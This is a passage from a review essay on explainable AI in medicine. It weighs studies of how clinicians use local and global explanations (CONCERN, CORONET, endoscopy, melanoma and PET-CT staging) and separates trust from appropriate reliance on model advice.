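Some clinicians don't want this much detail. One physician saw CONCERN as an extra data point and a reason to double-check, and felt no need to know how it reached each score. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that how much detail clinicians need depends on how heavily they rely on the system. Liu and colleagues describe participants in another study who wanted to examine the reasoning only when a result surprised them. Keeping the full explanation one click away, as CONCERN does, therefore seems sensible.

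### How many studies favour local explanations

Liu and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, 16 of which dealt with explainability. They conclude that health professionals care most about local explanations, which 12 studies emphasised, while six emphasised global ones.

According to the review's citations, eight studies emphasised only local explanations, two emphasised only global ones, and four emphasised both, including the study by Tonekaboni and colleagues.

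Not all the participants were clinicians. Three of the 12 studies counted towards local explanations included software developers, researchers or people from other industries, and a fourth was a theoretical analysis with no reported sample size. Without these four, the count for local explanations falls to eight. Two of the four also counted towards global explanations, so that count falls from six to four and the ratio stays at two to one.

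The review has some errors that make the exact numbers less certain. One of its six studies on global explanations is missing from its table of included studies, and it attributes a sentence by Tonekaboni and colleagues to a different paper. The general finding is still plausible because it fits what the CONCERN users said about flagged patients. But the number of studies that mention a need doesn't measure how strongly clinicians feel it, and clinicians who are asked only about individual predictions will mostly talk about local explanations.

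### Five gastroenterologists and one endoscopy model

Storås and colleagues sent a questionnaire about explanations of their endoscopy model to five experienced gastroenterologists who were familiar with machine learning. The doctors disagreed about almost all of the explanations, which were ordinary heatmaps, single-concept heatmaps from concept relevance propagation (CRP), a plot of TCAV scores, and two displays of prototypes.

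| Doctor | Preferred explanation | View of the TCAV plot | View of the CRP heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary heatmap | Positive | Negative |
| 2 | Prototypes with their main concepts | Positive | Negative |
| 3 | Ordinary or CRP heatmap, depending on the purpose | Negative | Positive |
| 4 | None | Negative | Negative |
| 5 | Ordinary heatmap, CRP heatmap and TCAV together | Positive | Positive |

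Two doctors chose only local explanations, one chose prototypes, one wanted local and global explanations together, and one wanted no explanations. The third doctor would use an ordinary heatmap to detect a finding and a CRP heatmap to characterise it, so this doctor's preference depended on the task.

Some doctors liked the TCAV plot because it is brief. One thought it summarised many values well, and another found it useful for checking whether the model relies on the right patterns, which this doctor considered crucial for clinical acceptance. But one doctor thought it contained too little information, and another wondered how accurate the scores would be with more concepts.

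The plot showed no significant effect for instruments, but the pasting experiment found that insertion tubes do affect the predictions. The plot that three of the five doctors liked was therefore falsely reassuring about instruments. Their approval is evidence that the format is easy to read, but not that the scores are right.

Several doctors saw the extra information in the CRP heatmaps as a barrier to clinical use. Each concept needs its own heatmap, so adding concepts makes the display more complex. One suggestion was to combine the heatmaps into a single image with a different colour for each concept.

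The fourth doctor was reluctant to receive any explanations during a procedure and thought they would be more useful to scientists than to clinicians, but still rated the prototypes positively for model development. The doctor objected to the timing because endoscopists are already steering an instrument and watching a video, and an extra display would divide their attention.

Another concern was that a heatmap might highlight a different area from the one the doctor is looking at, because a model doesn't necessarily interpret an image as a doctor does. The doctor could then lose trust in a correct prediction.

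### Recognising when the tool is wrong

A local explanation can help staff dismiss a false alarm. One CONCERN user described a patient whose score had turned yellow because staff were documenting a lot for reasons unrelated to deterioration. Someone who knows that the system responds to documentation, and can see that documentation raised this patient's score, has good reason to discount the warning.

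Errors are harder to recognise when the model lacks the relevant information. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested this with CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19. It scores each patient from 0 to 3 and recommends admission above 1. The 23 participants, including doctors, nurses and other staff, judged five invented patients with only the score and recommendation, then five others with an explanation as well.

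The explanation had two parts. A scatter plot showed the patient among earlier patients, along with the earlier patients' predicted scores and actual outcomes, including cases the tool got wrong. A bar chart showed how much each feature, such as a blood test result, contributed to this patient's score.

Of the 23 participants, 20 said they were interested in the contributing features, 21 considered an explanation of the individual recommendation important, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain the tool was. These differences were not statistically significant. By contrast, none of the CONCERN users asked for a measure of accuracy or certainty until the interviewer brought it up.

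Yet the explanations did not significantly change CORONET users' satisfaction, trust or reported understanding. When asked how well they understood when and why the tool makes wrong recommendations, 13 participants (57%) gave the same rating with explanations as without. Four (17%) gave a lower rating, and the remaining six gave a higher one. The study didn't test what participants actually understood.

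Wysocki and colleagues suggest that the participants may have mistaken local explanations for global ones. The bars change order from patient to patient, which would puzzle anyone who read the chart as a general ranking of the features. This hypothesis is reasonable but untested, because the study didn't ask participants how they interpreted the bars.

They also suggest staff overlooked that CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19. It wrongly recommended discharge for two of the ten patients, who both needed admission because of their cancer treatment. One had kidney problems and a dangerous reaction to the breakdown of cancer cells after chemotherapy, and the other had also recently had chemotherapy.

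The bar chart couldn't have revealed this problem, even to participants who understood the chart well, because it shows the contributions of only the features that the model uses. The participants needed a plain statement that CORONET ignores complications of cancer treatment, which is the kind of upfront, global information about limitations that the pathologists in *Hello AI* had asked for.

Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong recommendation for the first of these patients, when no explanation was shown, and 11 did so for the second, when one was. The explanation might have helped, but the drop could also be due to differences between the two patients or to the order, which was the same for everyone.

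With explanations, participants took a median of 38 seconds when they agreed with the tool and 84 seconds when they disagreed, compared with 48 and 61 seconds without explanations. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias, in which an explanation that fits a person's first impression makes them stop thinking sooner. By the second set of patients, though, participants had also practiced the task and may have been losing interest.

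People who investigate errors afterwards have more time than ward staff and need different tools. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a prediction may be unreliable. If a small change to the slide would reverse the prediction, the paper recommends searching for the smallest such change. If the most similar training cases have conflicting diagnoses, prototypes can reveal this. If no training case is similar, a score based on the distance to known cases can flag the slide. The paper also advises altering the highlighted tissue and rerunning the model before concluding that the tissue caused the prediction.

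### The case for relying on validation

Some researchers think current methods can't provide what clinicians are asking for. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that these methods are unlikely to justify decisions about individual patients. The researchers would instead rely on rigorous validation, testing a model's predictions on patients from the hospital that developed it and from other hospitals. They caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

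*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) notes that many of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are black boxes. Requiring explanations for them would in practice mean adding a second method to explain the first one's output after the fact, which the paper advises against. A Harvard Catalyst article reports a narrower warning from researchers who found that heatmaps aren't yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology classed performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended.

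Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) reply directly in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*. They accept that some of the concerns are valid, but argue that explanations are still the main tool against losing control of AI systems, a danger that clinical validation alone can't prevent. Innani and colleagues take the middle position that explainability isn't strictly necessary in every case but contributes a lot to trust when a tool is new or the stakes are high. The philosopher Thomas Grote compares both strategies with a third, building models that people can interpret from the start, which he considers the most promising.

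Part of the disagreement is about what a doctor can learn from validation, which measures a model's accuracy across a group of patients. If the model is right for 95% of patients, she can expect about five errors in every hundred, but she doesn't know whether the prediction for her current patient is one of them. A local explanation would help only if it looked different when the model was wrong, and tests with known answers have shown that local scores can be wrong too. Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger case on this point, at least until someone has tested the particular explanation method on the particular model.

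Validation can also miss a fault that the test data share with the training data. For example, if insertion tubes appear mainly in a test set's normal images, the endoscopy model's reliance on them would improve its test results. Concept explanations prompted the pasting experiment that exposed this shortcut. That experiment is itself a form of validation, so the two approaches work best together for developers.

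### What clinicians ask for and what helps them decide

Interviews are good for finding out which questions clinicians have, and they can reveal problems a developer wouldn't think of, such as nurses changing their notes. They can't establish whether an answer leads to better decisions. The CORONET users wanted to see contributing features, but seeing them made no significant difference to their attitudes. The interviewer for the CONCERN study belonged to the team behind the system, so some participants may have held back criticism.

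*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, treats whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether people understand it, and whether it benefits patients as separate questions, each needing its own evidence. It recommends comparing people's decisions with and without explanations for the same AI predictions, and recording how often they catch errors, how often they rightly accept or reject advice, and how long they take.

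The single reason that many CONCERN users wanted would be worth testing this way. It would be quick to read on a busy ward. But in the made-up example, the doctor would see the frequency of vital signs and not the nursing notes, even though the notes contributed more to the score and might be what the doctor most needed to read.

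## Whether global or local explanations help people judge a model

Liu and colleagues report that health professionals mostly ask for local explanations. The most direct test of whether global and local concept explanations differ in how well they help people judge a model was done with pictures of zebras rather than medical images.

### Predicting a model's answers

Schrouff and colleagues asked 38 machine learning researchers and 40 practitioners to predict how an image classifier would label 40 pictures from the internet. For each picture, participants said whether they would call it a zebra themselves and whether they expected the model to. All of them received basic facts about the model, including its accuracy, examples of its training images and three of its predictions.

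One group of 27 received nothing more. A second group of 28 also saw global explanations, which showed how much six concepts, such as "striped", "horse shape" and "savannah", contributed to the "zebra" label in general. The remaining 23 saw the global explanations and the integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) scores for each picture.

| Explanations | All pictures | Model right | Model wrong | Disputed pictures | Agreement between participants |
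|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Global | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Global and local | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first four columns of figures give the share of the model's answers that participants predicted correctly. A picture counted as disputed if fewer than 80% of participants agreed on whether it showed a zebra. The last column measures how much participants' predictions agreed, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for completely.

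People who saw both kinds of explanation predicted about five more answers correctly out of 40 than people who saw none. Global explanations alone didn't help and may have done slight harm. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because the group without explanations scored 0.69 overall but no more than 0.68 on any of the three kinds of picture. This is far too small to explain the gain from local explanations, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the difference between 0.69 and 0.65.

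The task favoured local explanations. Every question was about a single picture, and a global explanation gives the same information for all 40. Many of the pictures were also edge cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their study may not have been a good test of global explanations.

Some participants in the third group said they combined the two kinds of explanation, giving a local score more weight if the concept was important globally. The global explanations may have become useful once people had local scores to apply them to. The experiment can't confirm this because no group saw local explanations alone.

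The local scores may also have revealed the model's answer. Because ICS scores are changes in predicted probability, high scores suggest that the model answered "zebra" and scores near zero suggest that it didn't. For the zebra–donkey cross, every score was zero and the model's answer was "not zebra". Participants could use this pattern to guess the model's answer without understanding the reason for it. Some wondered whether scores near zero meant "no" or whether the list of concepts was missing something.

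A doctor can see a model's answer on the screen, so she needs to judge whether it is right, not guess what it is. The study comes closest to testing this with the 11 pictures that the model got wrong, where the improvement from 0.68 to 0.74 was not significant. With so few pictures, the study could easily have missed a real effect. No clinicians took part, so even the clear result for the other pictures may not apply to medicine.

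### Four rankings instead of one

Global explanations are more likely to help when the question is about the whole model. Okeson and colleagues asked seven experienced developers what a model had learned, how they would explain this to someone outside the field, and what they would do first to debug the model. Three developers worked with the mortality model and four with the income model. They answered once with the usual ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value, and again after also seeing three other rankings.

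With one ranking, the developers tended to concentrate on three to five features near the top. They started to doubt their first answers after seeing four rankings. One developer, who didn't know which ranking to trust, said, "Now I'm a little hesitant." The first set of materials had included plots of every person's contributions, which showed how much the contributions varied, but few of the developers took this in until they saw conflicting rankings.

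Five of the seven took a disagreement between rankings as a reason to investigate. One worked out that a few outliers had pushed capital gain into the top three. Another found a group of people whose recorded diastolic blood pressure was below 20, which is implausibly low and suggested missing or mistyped values.

Three developers also looked for features that ranked highly on every list. This is a sensible way to find what matters for most people, but it misses rare, strong effects like concept B's in the hundred invented patients.

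The developers worried most about time. One said people in industry are often too rushed to explore several rankings, and that whether they would do so themselves depended on the deadline. The developers had used the new rankings for less than an hour, so they might get faster with practice.

All the developers saw the single ranking first, so some of their second thoughts may have come from spending longer with the model. Okeson and colleagues also didn't score their answers against known correct ones. The interviews are good evidence that seeing several rankings makes people more cautious, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate.

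### Trust and correct reliance

Caution is useful only if people are more cautious when the model is wrong. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, therefore distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how much a model's advice changes what a person does. Reliance is appropriate if people follow the model when it is more accurate than they are and ignore it when it is less accurate. Following a less accurate model is over-reliance, and ignoring a more accurate one is under-reliance.

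A rise in trust is not evidence of better decisions. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients, who each have either a melanoma or a harmless mole. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who rejects the model's diagnosis is right exactly when the model is wrong.

| What the doctor sees | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Correct diagnoses |
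|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 | 76 |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88 | 76 |
| Advice with an explanation that exposes errors | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation makes all advice more convincing. The doctor accepts more of it, and would probably report more trust, but she doesn't diagnose more patients correctly. With the explanation that exposes errors, she accepts the same amount of advice as she did without an explanation, but gets eight more diagnoses right. Researchers who measured only trust or overall agreement would choose the wrong explanation. To distinguish the two, they have to include cases where the model is wrong and count those separately.

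Nicolson and colleagues tested explanations on ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. The explanations were local and compared parts of each image with parts of training images, without naming concepts. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation, though this last improvement was not significant. Explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but had no significant effect on trust or appropriate reliance.

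The clinicians' reactions varied widely around these averages. One clinician agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by following it more often.

Local explanations may be especially persuasive. Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024) report in *Care to Explain?* that physicians trusted local explanations more than global ones, whether or not the advice was correct. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. Its local explanations highlighted part of the X-ray, and its global ones showed similar images from earlier cases. Similar images still explain the prediction for one patient, so the experiment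 compared two styles of explanation more than it compared explanations of one prediction with explanations of a whole model.

Trust can also fall while decisions improve. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports better accuracy, but clinicians gave the tool lower trust ratings when it showed feature contributions than when it showed a standard clinical score.

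### Named characteristics for melanoma

The largest of these experiments to use named medical concepts come from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that looks for characteristics dermatologists already use, such as white lines or black dots near the edge of a lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two characteristics of melanoma. The explanation lists the characteristics in that patient's image and outlines where the model found them. This local explanation doesn't show how much each characteristic contributed.

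In the study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, each diagnosed about 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first without AI, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis. It was 73.2% with the explanation as well, but this further rise was not statistically significant.

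Compared with the diagnosis alone, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own decisions by 12% and their trust in the model's by 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the model slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the model was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. That increase was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of 11, so the results don't rule out that explanations led clinicians to accept noticeably more wrong advice.

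Clinicians' trust depended partly on whether the model agreed with them. On a scale of 1 to 10, their trust averaged 7.55 when they shared the model's diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust also tended to be higher if the model named the same characteristics that the clinician had chosen in the first round. But a clinician and a model can make the same mistake for the same reasons, and an explanation would then make the mistake more convincing.

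The explanations for harmless moles had a fault that a global explanation could have revealed. The model's most common reason for calling a lesion harmless was "melanoma simulator", a mole that resembles a melanoma. It had learned this from a single dermatologist, who chose that label for most of the harmless moles in the training data. Many participants disagreed with the label. A doctor who sees one patient's explanation can't tell whether the label reflects something unusual about that mole or a general tendency of the model, but counting the labels across all patients would show that the model uses this one very often.

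In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each, first with an improved model's diagnosis and then with explanations too. Adding explanations raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant difference, but equivalent to less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

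The 2025 paper suggests several reasons for the different result. The new model was more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. Participants also saw only the explanation in which the model was most confident, which is close to the single reason that many CONCERN users had asked for. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear whether the shorter explanation caused the improvement.

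In both melanoma studies, participants always saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed. The 2025 paper argues that doctors rarely remember individual medical images, but practice or extra care the second time could still explain part of a gain this small. A group that repeated the task without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the model. With explanations, their gaze rested on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. This is reassuring for cases where they disagree, but a dermatologist who makes the same mistake as the model has no disagreement to prompt a closer look.

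### Six concept studies among 51

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which people, mostly clinicians, evaluated explanations. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer evaluators. Heatmaps and other attribution methods appeared in 37 studies and concepts in only six, including the endoscopy study by Storås and colleagues. The review compares results by type of explanation, not by whether the explanations were global or local, so it can't show which of the two works better.

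In the largest concept study in the review, Bashir and colleagues tested explanations of fetal ultrasound scans with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The review gives two figures for how often clinicians found the explanations useful, 72.4% and 75% of cases, apparently for different kinds of explanation. The explanations were presumably local, since the clinicians rated individual cases. The review classifies the study as measuring understanding and usefulness but not diagnostic accuracy, so it remains unknown whether the explanations improved diagnosis.

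Three studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison of attribution maps, a form of local explanation, with concept-based explanations. In two of them, Gulum and colleagues gave ten radiologists attribution maps. The radiologists found the maps hard to interpret and complained that they highlighted the wrong places. The maps also didn't help them detect lesions. Hamm and colleagues gave seven radiologists interactive concept-based explanations, and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scoring of lesions.

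Ud Din and colleagues think this suggests that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. That is plausible, but the studies used different designs and very few radiologists. According to the review, Hamm and colleagues also used heatmaps, and their explanations were interactive, so concepts may not account for all of the benefit.

The reviewed studies gave much stronger evidence that clinicians liked explanations than that explanations helped them catch errors. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found an improvement, as did 23 of the 34 that looked at diagnostic decisions. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of those found that they did. In one of the others, by Gallée and colleagues, six clinicians saw scores for named attributes alongside typical examples, and their confidence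 rose for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

Some apparent benefits of explanations may come from the model's prediction. In a study that the review rates among the more reliable, Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when the surgeons saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a local heatmap. The second increase was not significant, much as in the 2024 melanoma study. Of the changes surgeons made to their decisions because of a heatmap, 31% were for the worse.

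*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review that isn't limited to imaging, found equally mixed results. In 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. The review also found studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, as good explanations should.

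### Global, local and combined explanations on real cases

No published study appears to have compared global, local and combined concept explanations with clinicians on real cases. The closest is *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026), in which ten radiologists from eight British institutions judged how far lung cancer had spread on real patients' scans. They gave their own answer, saw a recommendation, and then saw an explanation, and could change their answer after each step.

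Each radiologist assessed one patient using a local heatmap, one using a global plot of high-level concepts, and one using a global decision tree that set out the system's rules. The radiologists were more willing to adopt a system with any of these explanations than one with none. Six of the ten liked the heatmap best, and the concept plot was the least popular because many found it too abstract.

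Popularity and usefulness didn't match here either. The heatmap had the lowest median usefulness rating, 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4 for each of the global explanations. None of the explanations had much effect on decisions. Only one radiologist in the study changed an answer after seeing an explanation, and that explanation was the unpopular concept plot.

The study can't separate the effect of scope from that of format, because the local explanation was a heatmap and the global ones were a plot and a decision tree. The radiologists also saw the explanations in a fixed order and with different patients. A consultant radiologist had written the recommendations and explanations, so there was no working model that the explanations could misrepresent. To isolate scope, researchers would need four groups of clinicians to read the same cases with the same model's predictions. One group would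 get no explanation, one would get global scores, one would get local scores and one would get both, with all scores covering the same concepts. Researchers would also need enough wrong predictions to compare how often each group rejects them.
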